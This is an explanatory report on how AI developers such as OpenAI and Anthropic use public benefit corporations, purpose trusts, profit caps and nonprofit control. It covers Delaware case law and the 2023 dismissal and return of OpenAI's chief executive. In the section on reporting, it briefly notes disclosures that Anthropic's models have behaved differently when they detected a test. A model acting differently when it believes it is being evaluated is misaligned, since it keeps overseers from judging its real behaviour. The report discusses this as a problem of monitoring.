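# Public-interest and shared-value governance of AI companies: public benefit corporations, trusts, foundations and pledges in practice

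## What problem are these arrangements meant to solve?

Several companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have built a public mission into their legal structure. Such a structure may require directors to consider people outside the company, let a body that does not share in the profits choose directors, or send part of the profits to charity. The two largest developers with such structures are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both have raised billions of dollars from investors while saying their purpose is to make AI benefit humanity. Their structures depart from the ordinary rules of company law, so understanding them requires knowing those rules.

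### How an ordinary company works

Most large companies in the United States incorporate in Delaware, so the state's company law governs much of American business. Stockholders, the people who own a company's shares, have a claim on its profits but do not run it. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a board manages the business or directs those who do. Stockholders elect the directors, normally at an annual meeting, and those with a majority of the votes can usually remove a director without giving a reason. The board hires and fires the chief executive, who runs the company from day to day.

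Directors also owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for those they serve. *The Delaware Way*, a guide from the State of Delaware, explains that loyalty requires directors to put the best interests of the corporation and its stockholders ahead of their own. Care requires them to inform themselves before deciding, though courts generally step in only for gross negligence. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision, even one that turns out badly, if most of the directors have no conflicting interest and the board acts carefully and in good faith. This gives boards considerable discretion. For example, a board that delays a product for safety tests can argue that a scandal would cost stockholders more than the delay, and a judge will probably let the decision stand.

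Directors of a for-profit company lose their legal discretion to pursue other goals when they admit that they are not trying to increase the company's value for stockholders at all. *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (2010) applied this limit to the classified advertising site craigslist. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, who held most of the shares, ran craigslist largely as a community service and published nearly all advertisements free. The auction company eBay owned 28.4%. After eBay launched a rival site, the two men adopted a "rights plan" that restricted eBay from buying more shares and made its existing ones harder to sell. They defended the plan as a way to protect craigslist's culture after their deaths. Chancellor Chandler, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, struck it down. He held that directors who choose a for-profit form and accept an outsider's money must promote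 the company's value for its stockholders.

Chandler rejected Newmark and Buckmaster's appeal to craigslist's mission, but he did not order the company to start charging. He noted that they could keep the culture as it was for as long as they remained majority stockholders, so their votes still protected the mission.

### Why some AI founders wanted something else

When Anthropic explained its governance design in 2023, it began by observing that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Directors are also often paid partly in shares. Directors' incentives therefore favour the stockholders' financial interest.

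How much this matters depends on who bears the costs of the company's decisions. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain for better terms or walk away, but the general public has no contract with the company and can do neither. Economists call costs and benefits that fall on such third parties externalities, and factory pollution is the usual example. Anthropic expected AI to produce externalities of unprecedented size, including national security risks, economic disruption and threats to humanity as a whole, along with enormous benefits. Governments normally regulate pollution. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were Anthropic's outside counsel on the trust's design, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company's founders believed no comparable body of law yet constrained AI developers.

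Competition makes the problem worse. A developer that holds a model back for testing may lose customers to one that does not, and Anthropic gave the urge to be first to market as an example of what its structure should restrain. But a company's charter binds only that company. The legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, expect rivals without such restraints to rush into whatever profitable opportunities a restrained company gives up, so they think restraint at one or two firms would do society little good. Anthropic hopes that a safety-minded company with leading models can start a "race to the top", but its charter cannot make competitors follow.

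AI companies also need capital. OpenAI planned to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation to raise money for a costly race against companies such as Google, according to Cyprus Mail's *Why OpenAI plans transition to public benefit corporation* (2025). Anthropic likewise held that its safety research depends on building frontier models, and that commercial success helps to pay for them. Whoever supplies the money gains influence, with or without votes, because a board that will need another round of funding next year has a reason to please investors now. Fried and Reiter add that pressure also comes from business partners, founders whom the company needs to keep, and employees who hold equity and want its value to rise.

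The last concern is the possible size of the profits. If AI systems came to do a large share of the work that people are now paid for, much of the income from that work could go to the shareholders of a few companies. Apart from paying taxes, an ordinary company has no obligation to share any of it with the public.

### Three levers

Founders who want a different outcome can change what directors may or must consider, who appoints and removes them, or where the money goes.

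A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance stockholders' returns with a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Newmark and Buckmaster would have had a stronger legal position in a PBC, but Delaware introduced the form only in 2013. Anthropic adopted it but judged it insufficient. Directors of a PBC may sometimes put the public first, but they have no particular reason to do so, because stockholders can still elect and sue them.

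A company can go further by changing who appoints its directors. Section 141 of the Delaware Code allows a company's certificate of incorporation, its founding charter, to give the holders of any class of shares the right to elect one or more directors. Generally, only those holders can remove those directors without cause. A company can therefore create a share with a great deal of control and almost no claim on profit, and choose who holds it. If the founders hold such shares, the mission depends on their commitment to it. A nonprofit can hold the power instead, as at OpenAI, or a purpose trust can, as at Anthropic. In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for named beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees misbehave. A purpose trust serves a goal and has no such beneficiaries, so its founding documents or the law must give somebody else the right to enforce it.

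A profit cap or an equity pledge can redirect some of the wealth a company creates, but neither changes who makes the company's decisions. Under a cap of ten times the original investment, an investor who puts in $10 million can receive at most $100 million, and any further profit due on that stake goes to a charitable body. Until the investor reaches that limit, they gain from each extra dollar exactly as before, so the cap does little to reduce commercial pressure until the company is extremely profitable. An equity pledge is a promise by a founder, an employee or the company to give away shares or the proceeds from selling them.

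| Lever | Arrangement | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| What directors weigh | Public benefit corporation | Directors must balance returns with a public benefit | Stockholders elect the directors |
| Who appoints directors | Nonprofit control | A nonprofit chooses the company's directors | The company still needs investors' money |
| Who appoints directors | Purpose trust | Trustees elect some or all directors | The company still needs investors' money |
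| Who appoints directors | Founder shares | Founders keep enough votes to choose directors | Founders may change their minds |
| Where the money goes | Profit cap | Returns above a limit go to charity | Investors may still elect the directors |
| Where the money goes | Equity pledge | Shares or sale proceeds go to charity | The owner usually keeps the votes until the gift |

### Shared value and its critics

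A more optimistic view holds that companies can do much good without any of these devices, because profit and social progress often go together. Its best-known statement is *Creating Shared Value* (2011), by the strategy scholar Michael Porter and the consultant Mark Kramer. The paper urges companies to redefine their purpose as earning profits in ways that also meet society's needs. A company might design products for needs the market has neglected, make its suppliers more productive while reducing waste, or strengthen the local industries around it. The food company Nestlé, which Porter and Kramer had worked with as consultants, published regular reports under the shared value label.

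Crane, Palazzo and colleagues made the best-known academic criticism of shared value in *Contesting the Value of “Creating Shared Value”* (2014). They credited Porter and Kramer with getting social goals onto the agenda of senior managers, but called the idea unoriginal, naive about whether companies obey the law, and shallow in its view of what companies owe society. Their strongest objection for AI companies is that shared value ignores cases in which social and economic goals conflict. A clothing brand that paid its suppliers enough for a living wage might lose a large part of its profit, and redesigning the business would not remove that cost. Crane and colleagues feared that managers would pick the easy projects, publicise them, and leave the harmful core of the business unchanged.

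Porter and Kramer replied in the same journal that obeying the law and limiting harm are prerequisites for shared value, and that the idea had spread because it appeals to corporate self-interest. Crane and colleagues saw this as a concession, since they thought the prerequisites contained all the hard trade-offs. *Beyond the "win-win"*, a later article in that journal, finds the framework useful where both sides gain but of little help to managers where one side must lose.

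Anthropic's reasoning fits this division well. The company said that public benefit and commercial success do not conflict in most of its daily decisions and often reinforce each other, which is close to what Porter and Kramer would predict. It wanted a special structure for the rare, extreme cases in which they do conflict. Shared value does not help in those cases because managers may adopt or drop it as they please, whereas a binding duty applies even when compliance is expensive. Shared value also gives outsiders no right to sue and does not change anyone's voting power.

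### A legal form and a private label

Public benefit corporations are easy to confuse with "B Corps", and the difference matters for judging what a company has committed to. "Benefit corporation" is a legal status that a company acquires by putting certain terms in its charter. Delaware's version is the public benefit corporation (PBC), and both Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are PBCs. "B Corp" is a certification from B Lab, a private nonprofit founded in 2006. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *I Want to Be a B Corp* (2020), compares the certification to organic labeling.

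B Lab's *Benefit Corporation vs. B Corp* (2023) explains how benefit corporation status relates to B Corp certification. To be certified, a company must meet B Lab's standards on matters such as the treatment of workers and the environment, publish its results, and reapply every three years. It must also make a legal commitment to consider everyone its decisions affect, which for a corporation in a state with a benefit corporation law means becoming a benefit corporation first. A benefit corporation does not have to seek certification, has no set performance standard to meet, and reports on itself. According to B Lab's *B Corp Turns 20* (2026), 51 jurisdictions had benefit corporation laws by May 2026, and more than 10,700 companies were certified. B Lab is now tightening its rules, with minimum thresholds on seven topics and checks by independent auditors. None of these standards or checks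 applies to a company merely because it is a PBC, so the legal form is evidence of what the company's charter contains but not of how the company behaves.

### The cost of insulating directors

Putting directors out of investors' reach shields them from pressure to pursue profit, but it also stops stockholders from replacing directors who are incompetent, self-serving or simply wrong. The craigslist case shows why that matters even when the mission is attractive. Chandler said he admired Newmark and Buckmaster's wish to serve communities, but he found that they had adopted the rights plan to punish eBay for competing with them and had then used culture as a pretext. Stockholders can judge a board's performance at least roughly by the share price. There is no similar measure of "benefit to humanity", so directors can more easily misjudge it or use it as an excuse.

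Fried and Reiter have developed this worry furthest. They call people who can override investors for the sake of a mission "guardians", and describe them as "agents without principals". Most critics fear that guardians will give way to commercial pressure, but Fried and Reiter think they may also overreach, harming both investors and their own cause. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. The consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 and accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and in 2022 Unilever enabled the licensee to keep selling permanently, the opposite of what the directors wanted.

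Fried and Reiter see a similar pattern in the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss its chief executive in 2023. The evidence is thin, since they know of only three companies with guardians of this kind: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Fried has also served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. And the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's lasted about two decades before it broke down in public. But their argument about incentives does not depend on the number of cases. The legal structure cannot determine whether someone whom nobody can remove will use that freedom well or badly.

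One compromise is to let investors remove the guardians, but only by a very large majority. Anthropic's trust has such a provision. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Fried told Gioino (2026) that he would expect guardians to back off from any plan that investors strongly disliked. He thinks this is what makes the structure workable. It is also the main weakness in how the structure protects the public, because investors are most likely to threaten such a vote when the mission is costing them the most money.

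## What must a public benefit corporation do, and who can enforce it?

Sections 361 to 368 of Delaware's corporation code govern public benefit corporations (PBCs). Under Section 361, the ordinary rules of company law apply to a PBC except where the other sections change them. A PBC's stockholders therefore still elect the directors and have a claim on the profits. The other sections change what directors must weigh, what the company must report and who can sue the directors.

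### The duty to balance

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's certificate of incorporation to identify at least one specific public benefit. It defines a benefit broadly, as any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. Its examples include religious and technological effects. The law sets no minimum size for the effect, and no official decides whether the goal is worthwhile.

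Under section 365(a), the board must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the certificate when it runs the company. The board must consider the people affected separately from the named benefit. If an AI company's data centre pushes up local electricity bills, for example, the board must weigh the neighbours' interests even if the certificate mentions only humanity. But the section doesn't say how much weight each interest should get, so a board could favour stockholders in nearly every decision and still maintain that it had balanced all three.

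Section 365(b) makes such a claim hard to challenge. Directors satisfy their duties if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes this as a business judgment rule written into statute. Owning the company's shares does not by itself make a PBC director conflicted, so a director with a large stake can vote to release a risky model and still count as disinterested.

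Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages unless they were disloyal or acted in bad faith. Under Section 365(c), a director who has no conflict of interest and fails to meet the balancing requirement is treated as having done neither, unless the company's certificate says otherwise. Before 2020, a PBC had to write that protection into its certificate.

### What the company must report

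A PBC must give its stockholders a statement at least once every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The board sets the objectives and chooses the standards for measuring progress. The statement must give "objective factual information" based on those standards and assess how well the company met the objectives. The statute doesn't require the company to report more often, publish the statement or submit to an outside standard or certifier, but the certificate or bylaws can.

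A developer could thus adopt the objective of publishing safety research, then report how many papers it published but not how often its models behaved dangerously. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reported that experts think Anthropic's mechanisms leave it wide leeway over how to measure its benefit to society. In *Berkeley Law professor*, Gadinis (2026), who teaches law at Berkeley, admires much of Anthropic's rule-making but also sees monitoring as the weak point. He points out that in corporate scandals from Enron to FTX, insiders knew about the failure well before outsiders did. An AI developer, however, may not know about its own failures. Gadinis cites Anthropic's warnings to investors that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, and that its monitoring does not cover every deployment.

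### Joining and leaving

Delaware law once made it difficult to become a PBC or to stop being one. Under the original 2013 act, a company needed the votes of 90% of its shares to adopt the form and two-thirds to drop it. Stockholders who objected to adopting the form also had "appraisal rights", which let them have a court value their shares and make the company buy them out. Legislators lowered the 90% to two-thirds in 2015, and in 2020 they abolished both the special votes and the appraisal rights. A company now adopts or drops the form through an ordinary amendment to its certificate of incorporation, which the board proposes and a majority of the voting power must approve, unless the certificate sets a higher bar.

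The 2020 amendments made the public benefit form easier to adopt, but the same majority can remove it, so it is weak protection for a company's mission. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, describes a Class F share that gives the co-founders' company 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Under the default rule, outside investors could not drop the form against the founders' wishes, or keep it if the founders and the board wanted to drop it.

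A nonprofit without stock, such as the OpenAI Foundation, still may not merge with a PBC, so a PBC cannot use a merger to absorb the charity that controls it.

### Who can sue

The public cannot enforce a PBC's mission. Under section 365(b), directors do not owe a person a duty just because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's certificate refers to humanity, but people who own no Anthropic stock have no claim under the statute. The statute also gives state attorneys general no role. They do supervise charities, which is how the attorneys general of California and Delaware came to set conditions for OpenAI.

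Under section 367, stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if together they hold at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they file. For a company listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. According to H2O, an online law casebook, an ordinary company has no such minimum for a derivative suit, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf. The rule for PBCs originally covered only derivative suits, but since 2020 it has covered any action to enforce the balancing duty.

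The dollar limit greatly lowers the threshold for suing a company as large as Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) announced the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in its November listing. At that price, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, or roughly one in every 47,000 of those sold. At the $965 billion valuation investors gave the company in May, a 2% stake would have cost about $19 billion. If the share price halved to $41.50, plaintiffs would need about 48,200 shares to meet the dollar limit.

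So a charity, a wealthy individual or a group of small investors could buy enough stock to bring a mission case against Anthropic. In a derivative suit, they would also have to meet the usual conditions, which include having owned stock when the company made the decision they are challenging. Investors who think the company gives up too much profit can meet the same threshold just as easily.

An unlisted PBC is far better protected from shareholder suits, because only holders of the full 2% of its stock can sue. The OpenAI Foundation would qualify at OpenAI Group because it held about a quarter of the stock after the 2025 restructuring, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. The Foundation can also remove the directors, which is quicker than suing them.

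### The first court ruling

Delaware courts did not rule on the duties of PBC directors until July 2026, although Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that are listed or plan to be. The case concerned MPower, which lends to international students. In January 2025 it was about to breach an agreement with its lenders that required it to hold $17 million in cash. Two investment funds that had lent it almost $109 million and owned about a quarter of its stock offered new money in return for the right to convert their loans into shares. The conversion price was eventually $2.25 a share, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021. Conversion would raise the funds' stake to nearly 85%.

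MPower's board gave the decision to a committee of three directors with no interest in the deal. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, looked for other offers, and approved the deal in March 2025. Stockholders with more than half the shares had objected and asked for a vote, but the company never held one. Some of these stockholders sued, arguing that the committee should have searched harder for a better deal.

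If MPower had been an ordinary company, the plaintiffs could have relied on the *Revlon* doctrine, from a 1986 Delaware case. It requires directors who are selling control of a company to seek the best price reasonably available, and courts examine such sales more closely than everyday decisions. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, Vice Chancellor Cook (2026) held that this duty does not bind PBC directors because it contradicts their duty to balance competing interests. He left open whether courts should still examine such sales more closely, perhaps by asking whether the directors' balancing was reasonable.

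Cook dismissed the case under section 365(b). The plaintiffs accepted that the three directors were disinterested, so they had to show that the committee was uninformed or that its decision was indefensible. Cook ruled that to show the committee was uninformed, they had to allege failures concerning all three interests that PBC directors must balance, but their complaint dealt only with price. He judged the decision itself by the test for corporate waste, which is met only if the company got essentially nothing for what it gave. The decision did not meet that test because MPower had received money it urgently needed.

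The plaintiffs later argued that the committee had never balanced anything, but they had left this out of their complaint and had no evidence for it. Cook noted that they could have asked to inspect the company's records before filing it. He added that section 365(c) seemed to rule out treating a failure to balance as bad faith when the directors have no conflict, but the defendants had not raised this and he did not decide it.

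The ruling settles that PBC directors need not put price first. It tells us much less about whether a court would ever act against directors who neglected the public benefit, because the plaintiffs' real grievance was dilution. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) adds that stockholders also cannot sue the other party to a deal for helping directors breach their duties, because the law treats protected directors as having met them.

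### Takeovers

The ruling supports an argument that Gadinis made to Ortutay about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Gadinis argued that Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their fiduciary duties by rejecting it, even if they believed Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum. A public benefit charter is meant to avoid that situation. Directors of a PBC could have weighed the effect on public debate against the premium for stockholders.

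Gadinis somewhat understates the freedom of an ordinary board. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026) explains that *Revlon* generally applies once directors have decided to sell or transfer control. Before then, they can refuse an offer if they believe that independence will be worth more to stockholders in the long run. But their reason must concern value to stockholders, and a very high bid leaves them few such reasons. PBC directors can refuse because of who the buyer is and what the buyer would do. For this reason, some lawyers call the PBC form a "sweet pill", after "poison pill", the common name for rights plans like craigslist's.

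But the PBC form does not oblige directors to refuse a takeover bid. If Twitter had been a PBC, its board could have considered the effect on public debate and still accepted Musk's offer. At MPower, the same freedom from a duty to seek the highest price protected directors who handed over control while most of the stockholders objected. Where investors elect the board, they can replace directors who turn down a bid they want. At Anthropic and OpenAI, ordinary investors do not choose most of the directors, which would be a bigger obstacle to a hostile buyer than the PBC statute.

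### What the two missions commit their companies to

The public benefit named in the certificate is the part of the balance that a company writes itself, so the wording matters. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". In its 2021 certificate, which the software developer Willison (2026) quoted, the purpose instead ended "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity".

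OpenAI Group has the same mission as the nonprofit that controls it, as the California Attorney General's *Final Executed MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) requires. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives that mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

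Anthropic's clause describes an activity, developing advanced AI, and a way of doing it, responsibly. One could check, at least roughly, whether the development is responsible by comparing it with what a careful developer would do or with the company's own published safety policy. "Advanced AI" plainly covers the models the company sells today. The clause also assumes that the company will develop AI, so it would give little support to a board that wanted to stop development altogether.

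OpenAI's clause describes a result and does not mention OpenAI building anything, so OpenAI could stop its own development, help another developer, and still be consistent with the clause. The phrase "all of humanity" also concerns how the benefits are distributed, which Anthropic's wording does not address. A stockholder could argue that a system whose benefits went to one country failed the mission. But the clause is about AGI, a term without an agreed test, and a board accused of mishandling today's products could reply that AGI does not yet exist.

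Anthropic's change of wording made its conduct easier to challenge in one way and harder in another. Under the 2021 version, the company could have defended almost any better model as a "technological improvement". The present version makes that defence harder, because a technical advance might be bad for humanity in the long run. But the word "long-term" also means that much of the evidence lies in the future. A board can defend a release that does harm today as necessary for staying influential later, and no court could easily show that the board was wrong.

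Neither clause contains anything as definite as a promise not to release a model that fails a specified test. The statute would allow such a promise, but a company raising money to build an unpredictable technology has an obvious reason to avoid it, since a test written into a certificate can become obsolete within a year. Without it, a plaintiff has very little to measure the directors' conduct against.

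### A profitable model and a safety warning

Suppose an AI company has finished a model that should earn $3 billion in its first three months. Internal tests suggest the model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Fixing this will take three months, and the directors expect to permanently lose some customers to a rival.

The board of an ordinary company may delay the release to avoid lawsuits, new regulation or a ruined reputation. It may not delay the release solely to prevent deaths that would never cost the company anything. An earlier ruling that Cook quoted holds that other groups' interests "may be considered only instrumentally", as a means of serving stockholders. The craigslist case suggests, though, that the directors would be at legal risk only if they put on record that they were knowingly making stockholders poorer.

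PBC directors can record the danger to the public in the minutes as a reason in its own right, even if the company never recovers the money. They must still weigh the $3 billion, and they may decide that it matters more. If they have studied the test results and have no conflict of interest, section 365(b) will probably protect them whether they delay the model or release it.

A PBC can also adopt a stricter rule, as OpenAI Group has. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, OpenAI Group's certificate requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security questions. The lost revenue would then be no reason to release the model, so this is the only one of the three boards that could not openly choose the $3 billion over the warning. Directors could still bring in commercial arguments indirectly. They might claim that a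 company short of money cannot carry out its mission, or dispute whether a decision is about safety at all.

### Legal cover or real obligation?

Anthropic has presented the public benefit corporation (PBC) mainly as a source of freedom. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says Delaware law permits directors to balance the company's mission against other interests and gives the board "legal latitude". Anthropic's share prospectus instead describes this balancing as an obligation, which is closer to the statute, where it is compulsory. OpenAI goes further than the statute by describing a PBC as required to "advance its stated mission", when the law requires directors only to balance that mission against other interests.

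Critics of OpenAI's restructuring saw this gap as the main defect of the form. In a letter about OpenAI's revised plan of May 2025, Not For Private Gain objected that PBC directors have no duty to put the mission first unless the certificate adds one. A duty to balance protected the mission less than OpenAI's existing structure, in which the charitable mission came first, but more than a company like Anthropic would have protected it as an ordinary corporation.

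After *Drakes Landing*, the argument that PBC status gives boards legal cover is the stronger one. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, conclude that informed, disinterested PBC boards with a rational purpose should have significant protection and flexibility. They are partners at Wilson Sonsini, which advised Anthropic on its listing, but the ruling supports their conclusion. However, the protection doesn't depend on the board's motive, so a board can rely on it whether it gives up revenue for safety or safety for revenue.

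Directors still have some obligation to consider the public, since section 365(c) limits damages but not a court's power to block a decision. Stockholders with enough shares might in principle stop a release if company records showed that the directors had never considered the public. A careful board can easily avoid this. Greco and Guarnera advise PBC boards to record in their minutes that they considered each of the interests. That advice could produce only boilerplate, but it would at least put the public's interests on the agenda of a meeting that might otherwise have dealt only with revenue.

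A company can adopt a firmer duty in its certificate of incorporation. The certificate can treat a failure to balance interests as disloyalty, which would expose directors to damages, or require an outside body to certify the company's progress. It can also rank the mission above profit for some decisions, as OpenAI Group's does for safety. The statute permits these provisions but does not require them, so much depends on who controls the certificate and chooses the directors.

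## Why did OpenAI's nonprofit board fail to remove its chief executive in 2023?

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had unusually complete legal control of the company. Investors could not vote the directors out, and the directors could dismiss the chief executive if they thought the mission required it. They dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November. By late the following Tuesday he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. This happened without a court order, after OpenAI's employees threatened to leave and Microsoft, which supplied the company's computing power, offered to hire them.

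### A charity in control of a company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit corporation funded by donations. Its founding certificate stated that its purpose was to fund AI research and that the resulting technology would "benefit the public". A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors owe their fiduciary duties to its purpose. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, notes that usually only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. In Delaware, where OpenAI incorporated, even donors cannot sue.

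The founders came to believe that they needed far more money to compete. In 2019 they set up for-profit subsidiaries that could sell equity to investors, with a cap on what each investor could earn. Employees moved from the nonprofit into one of the subsidiaries and also received equity. The nonprofit stayed at the top, and its board continued to oversee the whole group.

OpenAI warned investors that it put its mission ahead of their profits, a priority that PBC law does not require. One subsidiary's partnership agreement required it "to give priority to exempt purposes over maximizing profits for the other participants". Exempt purposes are the charitable aims that earn a nonprofit its tax exemption. OpenAI's website advised investors to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation". In its statement on Altman's dismissal, OpenAI (2023) said that most directors were independent and that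 the independent directors held no equity. Those directors could vote for a decision that cost the company billions without losing money themselves.

### The five days

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, testified in October 2025 in a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an early funder who now owns a rival, accuses OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but thought it impossible while most of the board was friendly with Altman. Several directors then left in quick succession, leaving six: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Sutskever, and three independent members. The independents were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and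 Emerging Technology. A majority required four votes, so the plan needed every director except Altman and Brockman.

At the independent directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo. Its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever sent it to the three independent directors as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

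On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman was leaving. It said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work, but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed.

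The dismissal also endangered an upcoming deal for employees to sell some of their shares to a group led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price, according to The Information's *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*. That night the sale looked safe again because staff were working to bring Altman back.

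Over the same weekend, the board discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over the combined company. Sutskever recalled that he was very unhappy with the idea and that the other directors were much more open to it. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft, and it assured OpenAI's other employees that they could have jobs there too. That day, OpenAI employees circulated an open letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. By evening more than 737 people had signed it, according to McKay's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*. OpenAI had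 about 770 employees. Sutskever also signed the letter and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

Late on Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. The former technology executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined him. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024. The share sale resumed at the original valuation, and buyers were ready to take up to $1 billion of stock, possibly more, according to The Information's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*.

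### Was it about safety?

Within days, Shear denied the common assumption that the board had acted to slow down a dangerous technology. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil* (2023) quotes him saying that the board did not act over a "specific disagreement on safety" and did not oppose selling AI products.

In December 2023 a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the old board had described its reasons accurately in its public statement and had acted within its "broad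 discretion". But it also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the directors had acted in haste, without a full inquiry and without hearing his side.

The review is limited evidence because OpenAI did not publish the full report (OODAloop, 2024) and the directors who commissioned it had joined the board when Altman returned. But its main finding fits what the former directors have said since. McCauley's testimony at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 was mostly about Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," The Mendocino Voice (2026) quotes her as saying. Murati, who was not a director, testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*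 (2026). Altman told the same court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not tried to deceive the board.

Safety and trust are hard to separate at a company like OpenAI, because a part-time board learns about safety tests mainly from the managers who run them. If the board cannot believe the chief executive, it cannot tell whether a model is safe to release, even if it has no complaint about any particular model. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had misled the board several times about OpenAI's safety processes and had not told it about the launch of ChatGPT (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). The directors could therefore have had a mission-based reason to remove Altman without a safety incident to point to, which made the reason much harder to explain to others.

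### What the board did not control

The board never lost its legal power. Even after Sutskever changed sides on Monday, the independent directors held three of the four remaining seats, so they could have refused to resign, kept Shear and waited. They gave way because people over whom the board had no authority controlled what the company needed to operate.

The employees were the most important of these. Directors cannot make employees stay, and skilled AI researchers had no trouble finding work in 2023. The share sale also gave many of them an immediate reason to want Altman back. If OpenAI's staff had sold the whole $1 billion in shares, they would have received about $1.3 million each on average, though former employees and other holders could sell too. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites a report that investors were pulling out of such deals and considering valuing their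 OpenAI stock at zero.

Money was probably not the employees' only reason for signing. The signatories complained about the directors' competence, and many seem to have been loyal to Altman. Sutskever, who held a large stake, testified that he had not been worried about losing it. He changed his mind about Altman because he thought that otherwise "the company would be destroyed", according to *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman* (Hemmadi, 2026). No evidence shows which employees signed for the money and which signed because they thought the board had behaved badly.

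Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, much of it reportedly as credit for using its data centres. Altman had told an interviewer earlier that year that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers. Microsoft had a less drastic option, and offered to hire all of OpenAI's employees. This made their threat to resign believable, because they would not have to look for work or find another source of computing power. Microsoft could also expect to do well whichever side won, and its shares rose to a record on the Monday. It had no vote on OpenAI's board, but *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged at the trial that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 people who might join the board if Altman returned.

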